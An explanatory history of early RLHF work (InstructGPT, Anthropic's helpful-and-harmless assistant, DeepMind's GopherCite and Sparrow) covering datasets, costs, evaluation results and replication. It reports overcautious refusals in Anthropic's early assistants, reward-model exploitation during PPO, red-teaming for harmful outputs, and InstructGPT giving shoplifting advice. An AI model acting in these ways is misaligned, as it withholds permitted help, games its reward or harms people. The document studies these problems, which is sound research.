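Most of the demonstrations were also short. Half of those for contractors' prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, about the length of a sentence, and half of those for customers' prompts had 39 or fewer. Based on their average lengths, all the demonstrations, including those set aside for validation, total about 620,000 tokens. That is roughly the text of four or five novels, an amount of writing that a university department could have paid for.

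Of the customers' prompts, OpenAI kept no more than about 200 from each customer, and it removed near-duplicates and personal information. Contractors sorted the prompts for the reward model by use:

| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Writing new text | 45.6% |
| Questions without a given source | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
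| Other | 3.5% |
| Questions about a given text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |

Little of this resembles the public datasets others had trained on. Summarization, the subject of most of OpenAI's earlier work on RLHF, makes up about 4% of the prompts. Researchers outside the company had been guessing what people wanted from a general assistant. They could now match their own data to these proportions, and they also had several dozen invented prompts modeled on real ones. Early API users were not typical of the public, because for most of the project OpenAI picked them from a waiting list that began with its own employees and so favored people in their networks.

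To choose contractors, the researchers measured how often candidates agreed with them on which texts were sensitive and how to rank outputs, looking for about 75 percent agreement on each. They also graded candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts. They told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

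### Who could have copied it

Google was in the best position to carry out the three steps, since it already had the pretrained model behind FLAN and the paid judges behind LaMDA. It could have done so without the InstructGPT paper, which later gave it OpenAI's settings as well.

Those settings are quite complete, with learning rates and batch sizes for each step and model size. They also come with some warnings. For instance, without pretraining text, every PPO run on the two smaller models failed above a certain learning rate. PPO started from a version of the SFT model trained for two passes through the demonstrations with 10 percent pretraining text mixed in, not from the 16-pass version used in the comparisons.

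Ouyang and colleagues state in the conference version's checklist that they specify all the training details but do not provide the code and data needed to reproduce the main experiments. They also omit the total they paid the labelers, so an outsider could not draw up a budget from the paper.

A smaller company or a university group had no language model the size of GPT-3, but it could have started with a smaller public one such as T5. It could have had contractors write the demonstration prompts, as OpenAI had. The other two steps would have required tens of thousands of realistic requests, and it had no customers to send them. It could have asked contractors to write these too, in the proportions OpenAI had published. It is unclear whether this would have worked as well. OpenAI trained its first InstructGPT model only on contractors' prompts, but used only supervised fine-tuning, and it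 reported no model trained with all three steps on such prompts alone.

### How much labelers preferred InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues ran their main test on prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. The figure was 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt began with text meant to get it to follow instructions. Labelers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3.

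The test prompts favored InstructGPT in one respect, because customers had written them for its earlier versions. The researchers therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to ordinary GPT-3, many of them written as unfinished documents, and the results hardly changed.

The labelers who judged the models had also produced the training data, so the models might have learned the tastes of about 40 people. OpenAI hired a second group who had no part in the training and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group.

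The researchers also divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by the labelers they were trained on and 69.6 percent of those made by the fifth group. This is good evidence against the narrow worry about 40 people's tastes. It is weaker evidence about the wider public, since all the labelers came from the same two hiring services and worked almost entirely in English.

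Labelers also found that InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21 percent of the time against 41) on tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only information from the given text. In the March version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They changed this to "more often" in the conference version, where they thank two of the test's creators for pointing out that its automatic scoring had exaggerated the gains. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two standard tests of social bias.

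The labelers preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73 percent of the time, a larger margin than the 58 percent that Nakano and colleagues had found for PPO in WebGPT. Reinforcement learning may not account for all of this preference, because the two InstructGPT models also differed in their training data. The SFT model learned from about 13,000 prompts, most of them written by contractors, while the full method also used judgments on 33,000 more, most of them from customers.

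A fairer comparison would have trained the SFT model to imitate the outputs that labelers ranked highest. Ouyang and colleagues mention this simpler use of the data as future work, and it is close to how OpenAI trained text-davinci-002.

### GPT-3 trained on the FLAN and T0 data

In early 2022, instruction tuning was the obvious way to make a model follow requests without paying for human judgments. To find out how well it served the company's customers, OpenAI's researchers trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on Google's FLAN data and, separately, on an extended version of the T0 data. All the models compared therefore started from the same pretrained network and differed only in their later training.

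FLAN has about 1.2 million examples and the T0 collection has 96 million, so the researchers sampled about one million from T0 to make the amounts similar. They tried different learning rates and saved each model at several points during training, then chose the version whose answers to customers' prompts scored highest with InstructGPT's reward model. The scores for FLAN had leveled off after about 400,000 examples, so more training on the same data would probably not have helped.

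Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time. FLAN and T0 were trained on a million examples from academic datasets. For these customers, both did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a good opening text, which two researchers had found in an hour-long search.

The FLAN and T0 models also lost to the SFT model, which was trained on about 13,000 demonstration prompts and no comparisons. The researchers call them "slightly worse", but in their results labelers preferred the SFT model to FLAN about 70 percent of the time and to T0 about 73 percent. So most of InstructGPT's advantage over instruction tuning was already present after the first step, before any reward model or reinforcement learning. This may have been the paper's most useful result for a group that could not afford to run PPO.

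Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, public datasets favor tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and questions with a known answer. These made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests, while writing new text and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. Second, public datasets can't easily match the range of requests that real users send.

The comparison favored InstructGPT because the prompts came from the service that had supplied most of its training prompts. On tests like those Google used, InstructGPT could have lost. Still, a company selling an assistant cares about its customers' requests, and before this experiment nobody outside OpenAI could have known how poorly the academic datasets represented them.

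### Requests that the training hardly covered

More than 96 percent of InstructGPT's training prompts were in English, and very few were about code. The model still followed many instructions in other languages and answered questions about short programs, which suggests that it had learned to follow instructions in general. The evidence is anecdotal, because the researchers selected prompts to illustrate the ability and did not count successes and failures. In one example, they asked in Swedish for a story about a frog in ancient Greece, and InstructGPT wrote it in English but kept the Swedish word for frog.

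InstructGPT also made mistakes that its training may have encouraged. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories about the benefits. The researchers attribute this to a lack of training prompts with false premises. The model also began its answer to a question about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed by saying that nobody could predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that labelers rewarded such hedging because their instructions told them to value modesty about what one knows.

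InstructGPT also helped with harmful requests. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee, whereas GPT-3 had only continued the prompt with more questions of the same sort. The researchers left for later work the question of when a model should refuse. An outsider who followed their paper exactly would have built an assistant that behaved in much the same way.

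### The cost, and what it proved

Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a whole day. For the largest InstructGPT model, supervised training took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning with PPO-ptx took 60, about twelve times as much. Together, these two stages used 1.8 percent as much computation as pretraining.

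Ouyang and colleagues conclude that, for their customers' tasks, investing more in this kind of training is currently more cost-effective than building larger models. This conclusion was as relevant to managers as to researchers. Each earlier RLHF paper had given managers a reason to hesitate, such as the mixed results on GPT-2, the narrow task of summarizing Reddit posts, or the finding that best-of-n did better than PPO. OpenAI had now applied the method to a product and reported how much computation the training used. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told AIwire that the techniques had been "validated in the real world" for the first time.

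The paper contains hardly any new ideas by comparison. Rankings, the small reward model and PPO-ptx are engineering, and they probably saved a capable rival weeks or months of trial and error without making anything newly possible. The evidence was harder to reproduce, because it required a very large model, a trained group of labelers and a year of customers' prompts. API users had already seen that the Instruct models followed instructions, but they had not seen how a cheaper kind of training would have compared.

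The press treated the announcement mainly as product news. AIwire's headline was about small models beating large ones, and VentureBeat's was *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*. Toxicity fell only slightly, and only when the prompt asked for respectful language.

Researchers were more likely to know the earlier papers. Eric Chu, an alumnus of the MIT Media Lab, called the work "fantastic" in *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an undated post from soon after the paper's publication. He described the work as the culmination of a series of papers going back to 2017, but still expected it to be "a big deal", even for people who cared only about making models more capable, because a model with a hundredth of the parameters did as well as GPT-3.

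Chu also wanted somebody to separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the human data. If the gains came mainly from the algorithm, a rival could have taken most of what it needed from the papers of 2019 and 2020; otherwise it would have had to collect its own demonstrations and rankings, because OpenAI had not released the ones it used.

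## December 2021 to April 2022: Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

Anthropic, whose staff included former OpenAI researchers, had begun paying people to compare a general assistant's answers before OpenAI explained InstructGPT. Anthropic described its first experiments in December 2021 and a full RLHF assistant in April 2022.

In the first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues looked for simple ways to make a pretrained model helpful, honest and harmless. By their definitions, a helpful assistant attempts the task and asks for missing details. An honest one gives accurate information and doesn't overstate its confidence or abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive statements and politely refuses to assist with dangerous acts. They considered a fourth criterion, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to correction,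 but left it out.

Only the second of the two Anthropic papers used RLHF. In the first, Askell and colleagues trained reward models, which Anthropic calls preference models, but did no reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues, who adopted the three criteria for InstructGPT, mistakenly credit both papers with RLHF.

### An assistant made from 14 invented conversations

Users of GPT-3 already knew that a few worked examples before a request improved the answer. Anthropic's researchers used a much longer opening text of 4,600 words, with 14 invented conversations between people and a polite, accurate assistant. The user's message is added as the start of another conversation, so the model is likely to reply in the same manner. The program stops the model when it writes the label for the human's next turn. Two researchers wrote the text without much planning, before the team had any tests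 to tune it for.

Anthropic tried the opening text on seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Without it, larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones. The opening text reduced toxicity, and for toxic requests the reduction was greatest in the largest models. This is a little surprising, because the assistant never refuses anything in the 14 conversations. On a test of writing Python functions, the opening text lowered the small models' scores but raised those of the two largest.

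The conversations in the prompt filled most of the 8,192 tokens the models could process at once, leaving room for only about 1,500 more. Fine-tuning a model on the conversations would free that space, but it affects the model differently from prompting. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 will predict 64 next. Fine-tuning on the same list teaches the model that such lists are common, so it predicts that the next text will start again at 1.

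Askell and colleagues therefore developed context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would with it:

1. They took a large number of passages, half from the pretraining data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and put the 14 conversations in front of each.
2. The 52-billion-parameter model read the result. At every token of the passage, they recorded the 50 most likely next tokens and their probabilities.
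3. They removed the conversations and trained a model on the passages alone to give the same probabilities, with all other tokens lumped together as a 51st option.

The loss is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions,

$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X|C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

where $C$ is the opening text, $X$ is a passage, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the one in training. Suppose that after a user's question the original model, with the conversations in view, gives a probability of 0.9 to a word that begins an answer, while the new model gives it only 0.3. If all other words count as one option, the loss is 0.79. Once the new model gives the word a probability of 0.8, the loss is down to 0.04.

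People who chatted with both versions preferred the one with the full prompt about 53 percent of the time, so distillation made the assistant slightly worse. But it gave Anthropic a usable assistant from 14 conversations, whereas OpenAI had collected demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

### When comparisons work better than imitation

Anthropic's researchers also studied when a reward model is worth training. They trained some models to imitate the better text in each pair and others to score it higher than the worse one, using the pairwise loss from 2017. They then tested how well each kind of model identified good texts it had not seen.

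Reward models did much better than imitation on three datasets where examples vary in quality by degree, including OpenAI's public comparisons of Reddit summaries, and their lead tended to grow with model size. There was little difference on six datasets where an answer is simply right or wrong, such as whether a program passes its tests. Reward models probably did better on the graded datasets because imitation has to use either the few best examples or many mediocre ones, while a reward model can learn from both texts in a pair even when both are mediocre.

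Most requests to an assistant have better and worse answers rather than one right answer, so the result favored RLHF for training assistants. The evidence is indirect, because recognizing a good answer is easier than writing one. Askell and colleagues argue that the two abilities are linked, since a model that can't recognize good answers will have trouble learning to produce them.

Human comparisons are expensive, so the team reduced the number they needed by first training the reward model on millions of judgments that the public had made for free. They then trained it on human judgments collected for the purpose. The public data included 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers and 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, ranked by users' votes. Another 1.4 million pairs were versions of Wikipedia sections from before and after an editor removed vandalism.

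This stage, preference model pretraining, made the larger models noticeably more accurate when only 500 or 5,000 pairs for the final task were available. It worked best when models first learned only to label the better text in each pair "good" and the worse one "bad". With 500 pairs, models trained this way were about 5 percentage points more accurate than models that had learned a full ranking, probably because a model has to unlearn a ranking of Reddit jokes before it can rank summaries. OpenAI's papers on RLHF do not describe such a stage, and any group with a pretrained model could have reproduced it using public data.

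### Chatting with two answers at a time

The second paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), added reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks, chatted with a model and asked for help with any text-based task. At each turn they saw two responses and chose one, and the conversation continued from there. An average conversation produced about four comparisons.

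For helpfulness, workers chose the more helpful and honest response. In a separate task called red teaming, they tried to get the model to say something harmful, such as how to rob a bank, and chose the more harmful response. The data came in three parts:

| Part of the data | Models that wrote the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
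| Rejection sampling | The same model with best-of-n, usually best-of-16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF models, updated about once a week | 22,000 | None |

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It selected about 30 regular workers for the quality and variety of their conversations. Researchers and workers agreed only about 63 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent in OpenAI's summarization project, and workers often preferred responses with web addresses that did not exist. The training still worked, so other groups could conclude that they might not need OpenAI's elaborate supervision of labelers.

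### PPO without demonstrations or customers

Bai and colleagues trained reward models of all seven sizes, first on the public votes and then on the workers' choices. They estimated that, for helpfulness data, doubling the number of comparisons improved accuracy about twice as much as doubling the size of the reward model. For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues had found that model size mattered more than the number of comparisons.

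PPO then started from the context-distilled model, so nobody had to write demonstrations of good answers to real requests. The reward was the reward model's score minus a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty usually took less than 0.1 off the reward, and the researchers suspected that it was unnecessary. InstructGPT had needed the penalty, with a weight ten to twenty times as large. The two projects differ in too many other settings for us to tell why their results disagree.

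PPO also needs prompts. Anthropic took 137,000 from the crowdworkers' conversations and generated another 369,000 by showing a language model about ten good human prompts and letting it continue the list. The generated prompts were about as useful for training as the human ones, so not having API customers was a much smaller obstacle than it must have seemed to a reader of the InstructGPT paper.

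### Weekly updates

A reward model becomes less reliable as answers improve, because its training data contains few very good ones. To measure this, the team split the comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used the first model for PPO training and the second as a check, similar to the validation model in WebGPT. In one experiment, the two models' scores agreed for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the language model had begun to exploit the first model's errors. Larger reward models were more robust, which is a reason to doubt that a reward model as small as OpenAI's, with 6 billion parameters, is always enough.

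To fill in the missing data, Anthropic had crowdworkers compare answers from its best RLHF models. It added these comparisons to the earlier data, trained new reward models and new assistants, and repeated the cycle about once a week for five weeks. It made several versions of the assistant available at once because a model trained with PPO gives less varied answers. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had recommended working in batches like this.

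In a controlled test, one model learned from 44,000 base comparisons and another from the same number drawn equally from all three parts of the data. Workers clearly preferred the second model, so the benefit of the later comparisons came from their better answers and not just from the added quantity of data.

### Reward and the square root of the KL divergence

Bai and colleagues noticed a regularity that earlier papers had not reported. For much of the training, the reward grew in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the model and its starting point:

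$$\text{gain in reward} \propto \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model it started from. Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the divergence.

Their explanation holds for any small change to the model. Suppose a model gives either a good answer, worth 1, or a bad one, worth 0, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. If training raises the probability of the good answer to 0.55, the average reward rises by 0.05 and the divergence is 0.005. At 0.60, the gain doubles to 0.10 and the divergence quadruples to 0.020. The reward changes in proportion to the change in the model because nobody had optimized the starting model for it. The divergence starts at zero and can't be negative, so at first it grows with the square of the change.

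If the rule is reliable, a laboratory could estimate how far a model must move to reach a given reward. The lines for models of different sizes were also roughly parallel, so training a small model might help predict the result of training a large one. The researchers present these uses as conjectures. They also suggest that a model on the straight part of the line is mostly choosing among responses it could already produce, not yet learning new skills. That would fit OpenAI's description of InstructGPT's training as unlocking what GPT-3 could already do.

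### What crowdworkers preferred

Workers preferred the RLHF models to the context-distilled model, and they preferred the models with weekly updates to those without. In a rough comparison, the models with weekly updates were at least as helpful as the context-distilled model using best-of-64 sampling. In WebGPT, best-of-64 sampling had done better than PPO.

Anthropic also hired professional writers to compose model conversations, then had crowdworkers compare the writers' answers with the assistant's. The crowdworkers preferred the assistant's answers 56 percent of the time (57 in the paper's introduction). The researchers warn against reading much into this, because many of the writers' questions were easy and not very realistic. When a researcher asked the assistant whether five is greater than seven, it answered yes. When challenged, it gave a confused reply about absolute values and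 ended by calling five the smaller number.

No human judges compared the assistant with InstructGPT, but Bai and colleagues published its answers to prompts from OpenAI's paper. To avoid picking flattering answers, they generated 17 per prompt and printed the one their reward model ranked in the middle. When asked why birds aren't real, InstructGPT had answered that they are made of feathers, bones and organs instead of flesh and blood. Anthropic's assistant answered that birds are very real animals and that it did not understand the question.

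### Small models lost ability and large ones gained

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not mix in pretraining text to reduce the alignment tax. It tested all seven model sizes on standard benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and several sets of science and trivia questions. RLHF lowered the small models' scores. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, it raised the average score when the prompt contained no solved examples and left it about the same when the prompt did. Trivia was the one exception among the large models. The effect changed at around 10 billion parameters, so a university group that tried the method only on small models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about large ones.

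RLHF also modestly improved the programming ability of large models that had been further trained on Python, although the human comparisons contained hardly any code. Giving the same models a prompt with a few examples instead of RLHF helped slightly more.

In the paper, Anthropic's answer to whether RLHF damages a large model's abilities is "an almost-categorical no", which goes further than its tests support. Its benchmarks covered neither translation nor the two reading tests on which OpenAI had found clear losses. However, both companies used HellaSwag, where PPO without pretraining text had lowered GPT-3's score but Anthropic's large models did not get worse. Anthropic started from a distilled prompt instead of demonstrations, which may have helped, but nobody tested this.

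### Helpful or harmless

Anthropic collected separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness, which let it measure how far the two conflict. A reward model trained on only one dataset did much worse than chance at picking the better response in the other. A reward model trained on a mixture could learn both, and the exact proportions mattered less for larger models.

Early versions of the assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to their own instructions, which had red teamers always choose the more harmful response. The data therefore showed what to avoid but not how to reply well to a harmful request. A flat refusal scored very well and was easy to learn. The researchers had hoped the assistants would act more like hostage negotiators, explaining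 why a request is harmful and trying to talk the person out of it.

Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. The researchers advised others to have workers choose the best response even when trying to provoke a bad one. Anthropic later used this process to train models on helpfulness data alone. These models were the starting point for *Constitutional AI* (2022), which turned to feedback from AI systems for harmlessness.

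### Side by side with InstructGPT

| | InstructGPT | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Mostly single instructions | Conversations of several turns |
| Starting point for PPO | Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations | Context distillation of 14 invented conversations |
| Source of prompts | Contractors and API customers | Crowdworkers and a language model |
| Harmful requests | Helpfulness first in training, refusals left for later | Separate red-teaming data, trained to decline |
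| Released to the public | Sample outputs, but no human data | Helpfulness comparisons, with the red-teaming data promised for later |

Bai and colleagues consider their method somewhat simpler than OpenAI's. In their view, the only essential steps are collecting human comparisons, training a reward model and running RLHF. If so, InstructGPT's first step, supervised fine-tuning, was optional for a group with a good prompt and a large model. They also write that OpenAI had trained no reward models above 6 billion parameters, which is slightly wrong, because Ouyang and colleagues had also tried 175 billion.

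The largest practical difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that an outsider could download Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and train a reward model for a general assistant without hiring anyone. Other groups later used the comparisons. Anthropic's researchers criticize companies that keep such data private, noting that a company may collect it from users and then cite their privacy as a reason not to share it. They propose keeping alignment data separate from commercial data from the start. OpenAI's prompts had come largely from customers, though the paper does not name OpenAI in this passage.

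Anthropic had no requests from paying customers and did not compare its assistant with models trained on the FLAN or T0 data, so InstructGPT remained the better source on both subjects.

### When Anthropic started

Anthropic's second paper came out in April 2022, roughly one to two months after the InstructGPT preprint of 4 March and two to three months after OpenAI's blog post of 27 January. That is very little time to build such an assistant from scratch, and Anthropic's two papers contain several signs that the company began much earlier.

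The opening text with the 14 conversations is the oldest part that can be dated. Askell and colleagues say they wrote it before the TruthfulQA test became available in September 2021. By December they were using a chat window that showed two answers at a time "to collect human feedback", and workers had already made about 6,000 comparisons between models in it. They also write that they studied reward models partly to learn what to expect from reinforcement learning, so they had already planned the next step.

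The instructions for crowdworkers contain a weaker hint. In an example of a bad answer, the assistant quotes a price for a flight on October 8th. Someone writing in the autumn of 2021 might well choose that date, but it could also be arbitrary.

The amount of data also suggests that Anthropic began before the blog post of 27 January. Even if the paper came out on the last day of April, the five weeks of online updates must have begun by 26 March. If Anthropic had begun only after the blog post, it would have had a little over eight weeks to collect the first 140,000 comparisons, or about 17,000 a week. Workers produced about 4,400 a week during the online updates. The earlier pace may have been faster, since a larger group of workers did the red teaming, but the team would also have had to write and debug software for running PPO on a 52-billion-parameter model in those eight weeks.

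Anthropic therefore almost certainly did not start its project because of InstructGPT's publication. The paper could have influenced the final stages, since Bai and colleagues cite it and borrow its prompts. If OpenAI had not published InstructGPT, the core of the method for a general assistant would probably still have become public within about three months of the date of OpenAI's blog post.

This is weaker evidence about groups with no connection to OpenAI, because people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew something of each other's work before either group had published it. Anthropic's researchers, like anyone else with access, could try the Instruct models on the API throughout 2021. They also thank Jan Leike and Jeff Wu, who both worked on InstructGPT, for comments on the draft of the December paper, and Paul Christiano for discussions.

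## March to September 2022: DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow

Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, so work at other laboratories is better evidence of what outsiders would have done. DeepMind is a British laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. On 16 March 2022, twelve days after the InstructGPT preprint, it announced GopherCite, a language model trained with supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning. GopherCite answers single factual questions and supports each answer with a quotation. In September, DeepMind followed it with Sparrow, which holds whole conversations.

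### Answers with a quotation

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built GopherCite from Gopher, a pretrained model with 280 billion parameters that DeepMind (2021) had announced on 8 December 2021. Gopher could invent convincing facts, and users had no quick way to check them. WebGPT dealt with the same problem by browsing the web. GopherCite uses a simpler search, in which a program sends the user's question unchanged to Google and the model reads long extracts from the resulting pages.

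The model then writes an answer, a page title and a passage from that page in a fixed format. While it writes the passage, the program can restrict it to words that continue an exact quotation. When asked where the ancestors of the domestic goat originated, GopherCite answered western Asia and quoted a page on how people first tamed the wild bezoar ibex there.

Menick and colleagues had Gopher write the examples in this format for supervised fine-tuning, instead of paying people to write them. They showed Gopher a few worked examples and had it generate tens of thousands of answers, and contractors picked out the good ones. They then trained Gopher on about 5,000 of these, much as OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on its models' best outputs. They stopped after only 60 updates to preserve Gopher's general abilities and the variety of its answers.

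Raters saw two answers to a question at a time. They judged whether each was plausible, meaning a sensible reply, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Then they chose the better one. An answer can pass one test and fail the other. For example, raters marked one GopherCite answer as supported but not plausible. It said that strawberries have their seeds on the outside because they are the only fruit that does, and it quoted a page to that effect.

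To find good raters, the researchers compared candidates' judgments with their own on 20 pairs of answers. Only 24 of the first 100 candidates met the bar of 85 percent agreement. Three more rounds of screening brought the pool to 113.

DeepMind trained the reward model on 33,242 comparisons using the pairwise loss from 2017, and also trained it to predict whether an answer was both plausible and supported. A program generated 5,817 of these comparisons from a public fact-checking dataset. The reward model had 7 billion parameters, one fortieth as many as Gopher. DeepMind seems to have chosen a small reward model independently of the InstructGPT paper, though Menick and colleagues did not report testing a larger one.

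### A different reinforcement learning algorithm

InstructGPT used PPO for reinforcement learning, while GopherCite used an older algorithm, advantage actor-critic (A2C). Like PPO, it compares the reward that an answer earns with a value function's prediction. The loss for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is, in simplified form,

$$L_{\text{A2C}} = -\big(r(x,y) - V(x)\big)\log \pi(y|x),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward, $V(x)$ is the prediction and $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer. If the value function predicts 0.6 and the answer earns 0.9, training makes the answer more likely, with a weight of 0.3. If the answer earns only 0.2, training makes it less likely, with a weight of 0.4.

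PPO also limits how far the model can move on one batch of answers. For this, DeepMind relied on the KL penalty. The full loss is

$$\alpha L_{\text{KL}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{A2C}},$$

and the team chose $\alpha = 0.1$. It also subtracted points for faulty output, such as a quotation that did not match the page. To save memory, it kept 48 of Gopher's 80 layers fixed during this stage.

RLHF worked with A2C, so a group that wanted to copy it did not need PPO or OpenAI's PPO settings.

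### How often the quotations held up

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on two sets of questions. One came from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches that mostly have short answers, and the other came from "Explain Like I'm Five", the Reddit forum also used for WebGPT. The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

| System | Natural Questions | Explain Like I'm Five |
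|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, one answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| After reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Supervised model, best-of-64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| After reinforcement learning, best-of-n | 74.8 (n = 64) | 66.9 (n = 16) |
| Gopher with examples in the prompt and a quotation matched afterwards | – | 42.1 |
| FiD-DPR, an earlier question-answering system | 58.3 | – |
| Answers and passages chosen by people | 83.5 | – |

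Reinforcement learning added about ten percentage points when the model gave a single answer, but choosing among many answers added more. On Natural Questions, the supervised model with best-of-64 did better than the model trained with reinforcement learning, as in WebGPT. The researchers suggest this happened because reinforcement learning had made the answers too similar for choosing among them to help much, and because they had trained mostly on questions from the Reddit forum. On the Reddit questions, reinforcement learning helped however many answers there were to choose from.

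The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, so the margins of error are six to eight points either way. The difference between 80.0 and 74.8 could easily be due to chance.

People also compared GopherCite's answers with human ones, with ties counting as half a win. The supervised model with best-of-64 scored 49.5 percent against the reference answers for Natural Questions. The best model scored 42.9 percent against the top Reddit answers that included links.

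GopherCite can also decline to answer, replying "I don't know" if its best answer's reward score falls below a chosen threshold. When the threshold was set so that the system attempted 70 percent of the questions, more than 90 percent of its answers to Natural Questions and more than 80 percent of its answers to the Reddit questions were plausible and supported. The reward model was better at picking out doubtful answers than the language model's own probabilities were. The InstructGPT paper does not describe this use of a reward model, which requires no further training.

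A supported answer can still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions that OpenAI also used for InstructGPT, raters found 59 percent of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22 percent truthful and informative. Plain Gopher scored 21 percent on the second measure.

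### When DeepMind started

DeepMind's web post on *GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) is dated 16 March, 48 days after OpenAI explained InstructGPT on its blog. The team went through six cycles of collecting judgments, training a supervised model, training a reward model and running reinforcement learning, four for short answers and two more for longer ones. If it had started on the day of OpenAI's post, the cycles would have averaged eight days at most, even with no time set aside for recruiting raters or writing the paper.

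Menick and colleagues write that WebGPT and LaMDA came out while they were developing GopherCite. WebGPT dates from December 2021, so DeepMind was already working on GopherCite before the InstructGPT blog post. GopherCite's reinforcement learning setup came from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, a February 2022 DeepMind paper by Perez and colleagues, so DeepMind could already train its largest language model with reinforcement learning before the InstructGPT preprint appeared.

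GopherCite's reference list supports this. The team credits its approach to the papers on video games, GPT-2 and summarization by Christiano, Ziegler, Stiennon and their colleagues. For the KL penalty, it also cites Jaques and colleagues. It notes that researchers had been developing reinforcement learning from human preferences for more than a decade. The list includes a page about OpenAI's API, which the team consulted on 19 February 2022, but not the InstructGPT post or paper. Someone on the team may well have read the post by then, but the earlier work is enough to explain the design.

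DeepMind still had a link to OpenAI through Geoffrey Irving, one of GopherCite's two supervisors. He had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI and had co-written the GPT-2 paper of 2019. A 2022 AXRP interview, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, introduces him as the leader of DeepMind's scalable alignment team and a co-author of the red-teaming paper. He could have brought practical knowledge that readers of the 2019 paper lacked. GopherCite is therefore strong evidence that a second large laboratory could carry out the three steps without the InstructGPT paper, but weaker evidence that the same was possible for a laboratory that had never employed anyone from the earlier projects.

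GopherCite is also evidence about only one task. Its raters never judged poems, business letters or code, and the team did not test whether one reward model could handle them all. The team had essentially built what a reader of OpenAI's three earlier papers could have built by the end of 2021.

### Sparrow and its 23 rules

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, moved from single questions to conversations in which a user asks for information and then follows up. They used Chinchilla, a newer DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's size. They turned it into a basic assistant with a prompt containing an invented conversation. Unlike Anthropic's opening text, this prompt included refusals, such as the assistant telling a user with a tingling leg to see a doctor.

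Sparrow also writes its own search queries. A program sends the query to Google and adds a passage of up to 500 characters from one result to the conversation, where the user can see it next to the answer. In the main rating task, people usually chose among four replies, two with such a passage and two without. Their choices therefore also showed whether the question called for a search. For example, a question about the radius of the Earth does, but "How are you?" does not. Sparrow ended up agreeing with raters about when to search roughly 90 percent of the time.

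The researchers then broke the general goals of being helpful, correct and harmless into 23 short rules. For example, Sparrow should not make threats, use stereotypes, offer financial advice, or claim to have feelings or a body. Glaese and colleagues based the rules on earlier research about harmful language and consulted a lawyer about the rules on professional advice. They do not consider the list complete.

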